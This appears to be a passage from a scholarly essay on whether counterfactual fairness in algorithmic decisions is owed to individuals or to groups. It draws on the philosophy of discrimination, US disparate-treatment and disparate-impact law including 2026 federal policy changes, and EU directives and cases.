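Two people who agree on a causal graph, on which of its paths are unfair, and on what it means to change an applicant's sex can still disagree about whether the start-up that favoured younger men and older women was fair. One might call it fair because sex had no effect on average, while the other might call it unfair because some younger women would have got the job if they had been men. Both have the numbers right, but they disagree about whether the firm owes fairness to individuals or to groups. Courts and governments have disagreed about this too.

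### The argument for persons

The case for judging a decision rule by its individual-level effects has two premises:

1. Discrimination wrongs particular people.
2. A benefit to one person does not cancel a wrong to another.

If both are true, an average effect of zero does not make a rule fair, because the rule may wrong some people while it favours others.

The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson (2015) supports the first premise. He argues that some discrimination is wrong in itself because it disrespects the personhood of the people it disfavours, and only individuals can be disrespected in this way. But the wrong he describes lies in an attitude, whereas an individual-level effect is a difference between two decisions. An interviewer who despises women may reject a woman who would also have been rejected if she were a man. Her sex then has no effect on the decision, but the interviewer has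 still treated her with contempt.

In *Episode 129* of the philosophy podcast Elucidations, Nethanel Lipshitz defends a simpler version. He argues that denying someone an advantage given to others is enough to make an act discriminatory and wrong, whatever the motive and whatever group that person belongs to. This makes the first premise true almost by definition, but it gives protected attributes no special role. An applicant rejected for having attached earlobes would have the same complaint as one rejected for being a woman.

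Other philosophers agree that discrimination wrongs individuals but explain the wrong partly by the position of their group. Deborah Hellman, in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), holds that drawing a distinction is wrong when it demeans people, which depends on their group's history and status. Sophia Moreau names three ways of failing to treat someone as an equal, any of which is enough to make discrimination wrong: unfair subordination, infringing a right to deliberative freedom, and denying a basic good. On these views, two individual effects of the same size can differ morally in a way that the structural equations do not represent. For example, in a trade that has long excluded women, taking a point from a woman may demean her when taking a point from a man would not.

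People also defend the first premise with the slogan that employers should treat people as individuals. Read literally, it would forbid hiring on exam results, since an exam result is useful only because of how others with the same result have performed. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, rejects this reading. He thinks the duty is to respect a person's autonomy, for example by giving reasonable weight to what she has made of her own life. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposes instead that decision-makers use all the relevant information they can reasonably get.

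Neither duty is the same as counterfactual fairness. An insurer could study everything about a driver, including his sex, and still charge him more because he is a man. A rule of hiring everyone over forty is counterfactually fair with respect to sex, but it ignores everything the applicants have done.

The second premise draws on an old objection to utilitarianism, made famous by John Rawls, that adding up gains and losses across people ignores that they are separate people. Moreau discusses the case of Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism who earned his living by letting people throw him for entertainment, until the authorities banned the practice. Moreau does not think the ban was wrongful discrimination all things considered, but she thinks he still has a moral objection to it, because it took away his work. So a benefit to others can justify a policy without removing one person's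 objection to it.

Lippert-Rasmussen's *Born Free and Equal?* (2014) poses a more serious challenge. It argues that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does, and it weighs harms and benefits across people, with extra weight for those who are worse off. A gain to one person can therefore outweigh a loss to another. But this view gives no special importance to an average effect of zero. The average counts each changed decision equally, whereas on this view the losses matter more if the younger women who lose jobs are poorer than the older women who gain them.

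Anyone who accepts the second premise needs a measure that counts opposite effects without letting them cancel. One is the "causal harm rate" in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, which is essentially the share of people that Chikahara and colleagues tried to limit. In a standard German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, the rate for the direct path from sex was 20.4%, while the gap in approval rates was 8.7 percentage points. The comparison doesn't show how many effects cancelled, because the approval gap also reflects permissible paths and confounding. The rate also depends on a causal graph that the lender itself publishes. In a simulation with a rate of 43%, omitting the arrow from sex to the decision reduced it to 1.2%, so a lender that made this error would appear to cause little harm.

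### The argument for groups

Defenders of group-level tests point out that policies act on populations. A college chooses an admission rule before it knows who will apply, so it can compare rules only by their expected results across all possible applicants. But the share of applicants whose admission depends on their sex is also a property of the population, so the college could try to keep that share low instead of aiming for an average effect of zero.

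Their second reason is that some disadvantages are facts about groups. In "Groups and the Equal Protection Clause" (1976), the legal scholar Owen Fiss argued that the American constitution should forbid state practices that worsen the position of a specially disadvantaged group, above all Black Americans. He thought the status of a group and the well-being of its members depend on each other. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young added in "Equality of Whom?" (2001) that comparing individuals can show who has less but not why. Comparing groups can reveal that laws, habits and institutions combine to limit the same people repeatedly, even if no single employer has treated any of them badly.

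An individual counterfactual does miss some of this, because it changes one person and leaves society as it was. If girls avoid engineering because they know few women engineers, the disadvantage depends on the number of women in the profession, which hardly changes when one applicant's sex does. Individual effects also leave out disparities that arise from a common cause, such as the lender's refusal to serve certain districts.

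The third reason is that unfairness to a group is easier to prove than unfairness to a person. No court can observe the decision a woman would have received as a man, and a standard doesn't protect anyone if violations can't be proved. Estimating a group average requires weaker assumptions. This is a reason to accept averages as proof, but it doesn't show that the average is what matters morally. It is also a weaker reason now that software makes some decisions, because an auditor can rerun a hiring program on one applicant's file with the sex changed.

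In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) argues that the two sides disagree less than they think. He uses "individual fairness" in the non-causal sense of Dwork and colleagues. His main argument, which Carey and Wu quote, is based on luck egalitarianism, the view that people should not be worse off through bad luck. A luck egalitarian has reason to narrow gaps between groups, since nobody chooses their race, and also to treat two people consistently if they differ only in luck. Binns concludes that the conflict comes from applying fairness measures without saying what made a situation unfair.

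He is persuasive about the underlying values, but a college still has to choose a policy. The extremes-only policy satisfied the group test while reversing every applicant's decision, and someone who holds both values has to decide whether that is acceptable.

### The average as evidence

On a middle view, discrimination wrongs persons, and the average effect on a group is evidence of those wrongs. The mathematics only partly supports this view, because a nonzero average proves that some individuals were affected, but the average can also be zero when individual effects cancel out.

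The view also leaves a problem about remedies. At the invented hiring firm, half of the rejected women lost the job because of their sex. Suppose the job was worth $10,000 to each rejected woman, and the files are too poor to show which women would otherwise have been hired. A court could award every rejected woman $5,000. The firm would pay the right total, but half of the women would receive $5,000 less than they were owed and the rest would receive $5,000 they were not owed.

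In the version that now guides the American government, the average is evidence of intentional discrimination. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, treats a disparity between groups as a way to "smoke out" such discrimination. This inference is much less secure, since sex may have a large effect on hiring only because an employer adopted a training requirement without thinking about women at all.

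### Five cases about individuals

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lawyers call such discrimination disparate treatment.

The test in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, the 1996 appeals court case that Nabi and Shpitser cite, changes only the employee's race or sex, so it is close to an individual-level direct effect. The court added that a dismissed worker can have a claim even if the employer hires a replacement of the same race, so a balanced workforce does not defeat the claim. The test is less like a direct effect when the facts held fixed include something the employer has already distorted, such as a performance review written by a prejudiced manager. Holding that review fixed hides the discrimination.

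In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), women had to pay about 15% more than men into a pension fund to receive the same monthly pension. The employer argued, correctly, that women live longer on average and so their pensions cost more. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because many women do not outlive the average man and the statute protects individuals. Here too the effect of sex on contributions is direct, and it has the same sign for every woman. Equal contributions still leave outcomes unequal, because women collect more on average over a lifetime. Bian and colleagues would call this action fairness without outcome fairness. The ruling is also hard to reconcile with the red-car example, in which the insurer could make its prices counterfactually fair only by using race.

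*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) is the case closest to the dispute about averages. Connecticut required employees seeking permanent promotion to pass a written test before it would consider them further.

| | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) |
| Promoted | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) |

The state argued that its "bottom line", the overall result of its promotions, favoured Black candidates. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that an employer cannot defend itself against people who failed the test by pointing to others of the same race whom it promoted.

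The difference in promotion rates can be split into a part from the test and a part from the state's later choices, much as path-specific effects split a total effect. The state promoted 17% of the white candidates who passed. Had it promoted Black candidates who passed at the same rate, 9.2% of all Black candidates would have been promoted, 4.3 points below the rate for all white candidates. Its later choices raised the Black rate by 13.7 points, to 9.4 points above the white rate. But those choices could not help a candidate who had failed the test.

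The likeness does not extend to the evidence. The plaintiffs relied on the pass rates of two groups, and nobody showed that any particular plaintiff would have passed if white. Justice Powell objected in dissent that the majority had confused a claim about group results with a right of individuals. A reply based on the middle view is that, if nothing else distinguished the two groups of candidates, at least 25.4% of the Black candidates failed but would have passed if white, which is at least 55% of the Black candidates who failed. The assumption is generous, but the calculation shows how a group figure can support an individual's complaint.

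*Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is discrimination because of sex. The Court reasoned by changing one fact at a time. If an employer fires a man for being attracted to men but keeps a woman who is also attracted to men, his sex made the difference. The majority also considered an employer who fires women for being too masculine and men for being too feminine. That employer might treat the sexes equally on average, but the Court said that firing both would double its liability rather than remove it. Of all the passages in these cases, this is the closest to the example of the coin that reverses everybody's decision. The weakness of the Court's method is that the result depends on what is held fixed. Justice Alito, dissenting, compared a gay man with a lesbian, and in that comparison sex makes no difference.

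In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a heterosexual woman said that her employer had passed her over for gay colleagues. The lower courts required majority-group plaintiffs to show "background circumstances", such as statistics suggesting that the employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down this extra burden. In causal terms, an individual-level effect counts whatever its sign, and a plaintiff does not need to show a group-level effect in the same direction for a court to hear her claim. The ruling concerned what a plaintiff must show at an early stage, and the Court did not decide whether the woman's orientation had changed the employer's decision.

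### Disparate impact and business necessity

Disparate impact is the other branch of the law, and it covers practices that are neutral on their face but exclude more members of one group. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the case about high-school diplomas, although the trial court had found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. As the Office of Legal Counsel describes the procedure, a case has three steps:

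1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The plaintiff shows that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The first step concerns the effect of the practice rather than the effect of a protected attribute. That effect is the gap between the groups with the practice in place, minus the gap without it. Suppose the complaint at the invented hiring firm is about the two points for being over forty. If the firm dropped them and lowered its pass mark from five to four, it would fill the same number of jobs and hire 30% of the women and 70% of the men. The gap would fall from 60 percentage points to 40. The age rule therefore has a disparate impact of 20 percentage points on women, even though sex has no effect on age and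 the rule is not on any causal path from sex to hiring.

When the practice uses a mediator, such as training, business necessity can justify the mediator's use, much as the label "permissible" does in path-specific tests. Unlike those tests, it leaves room for argument about degree, since an employer may have to show how well the requirement predicts performance.

The Office of Legal Counsel would make the employer's step much easier. On its reading, a practice need only be a reasonable way of serving a valid purpose, and aptitude tests, background checks and diplomas are presumptively job-related. This moves the law from the sceptic's viewpoint of Kilbertus and colleagues towards the benevolent one, which accepts a path until somebody shows that it is unacceptable. The reading also makes the third step harder, because the plaintiff's alternative must work just as well and cost no more, so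 a plaintiff who offers a fairer but slightly less accurate test would lose.

The opinion's main argument comes from *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results for fear of a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment. The Office argues that liability for disparities alone pushes employers towards decisions based on race. Equalising group rates can indeed require different thresholds for different groups. But an employer can also reduce a disparity without treating any applicant differently, by dropping a requirement that doesn't predict job performance. The Office replies that even a neutral change is discriminatory if its purpose is to alter the racial balance.

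Its reading also fits awkwardly with the law it interprets. *Griggs* held that good intentions do not excuse a practice that works as a "built-in headwind", and the 1991 provision refers to causing a disparate impact without mentioning intent. The Office answers that the trial court's finding in *Griggs* was doubtful and that courts should read Title VII narrowly to keep it constitutional.

### Federal policy in late 2026

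The opinion, dated June 9, 2026, is part of a wider retreat from disparate-impact liability. The Justice Department says the opinion helps implement Executive Order 14281, in which President Trump rejected such liability in 2025. The department had already removed it from its own rules for recipients of federal funds in December 2025.

Other agencies have taken similar steps:

- **Lending.** CFPB (2026), a final rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, took effect on July 21. Under it, as Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports, the bureau no longer uses disparate impact to enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.
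- **Housing.** The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January to delete its disparate-impact rules and leave the question to the courts (HUD (2026) gives the text). In a later notice, HUD proposed the same for recipients of its funds.
- **Consumer protection.** The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.
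- **Employment.** The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC, voted on October 28 to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records. It has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on hiring tests, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports. The federal personnel office, OPM, has removed references to those guidelines from its own hiring rules.

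None of this repeals the statute. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII and that state laws are unaffected. Former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). An employer who relied on it could still lose in court. Smith's *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in employment, housing, lending, education and healthcare.

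The Supreme Court agreed in October to hear a suit by parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, over admission to selective middle schools (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). Pupils qualify for an admissions lottery by their test scores, and those from richer schools need higher scores. The parents say that the district designed this policy to admit fewer Asian American children. The lower courts dismissed the suit because Asian American pupils still made up a larger share of the pupils admitted than of the applicants.

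That reasoning resembles the bottom-line defence in *Teal*, although the claim here is intentional discrimination by a public body, not disparate impact under Title VII. The result also depends on what the group's share of places is compared with. Suppose a group makes up 30% of applicants and its share of places falls from 45% to 35% under a new policy. Its share is still above its share of applicants, but ten percentage points lower than under the old policy. Neither figure settles the parents' complaint. The direct effect of race is zero for everyone, because changing a pupil's race while leaving her school and score alone would not change her chances. The complaint is about why the district chose the rule, and none of the admissions models includes that reason as a variable.

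### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union law draws a similar line but puts less weight on intent. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another "is, has been or would be treated" in a comparable situation. The words "would be" allow a hypothetical comparison, much like the one that defines an individual-level direct effect. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. This test is stricter than the one the Office of Legal Counsel proposes, and a claimant does not have to show that anyone meant to discriminate.

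The European Court of Justice reached a result much like *Manhart* in *Test-Achats* (2011), striking down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums. In other cases it has gone further than the American decisions described here. In *Feryn* (2008), a Belgian company's director had said publicly that the firm would not hire immigrants for certain jobs. The Court found direct discrimination even though no rejected applicant had come forward, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the first premise.

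*CHEZ* (2015) is an even harder case for the individual test. A Bulgarian electricity company mounted its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, too high for residents to read, and at ordinary height elsewhere. The complainant, who ran a shop in the district, was not Roma, but the Court held that the directive could protect her too. Changing her ethnicity would not have moved her meter, so her own protected attribute had no effect. A causal model would detect the wrong only if it included the neighbourhood's ethnic make-up as a protected attribute, as in the multi-level approach of Mhasawade and Chunara.
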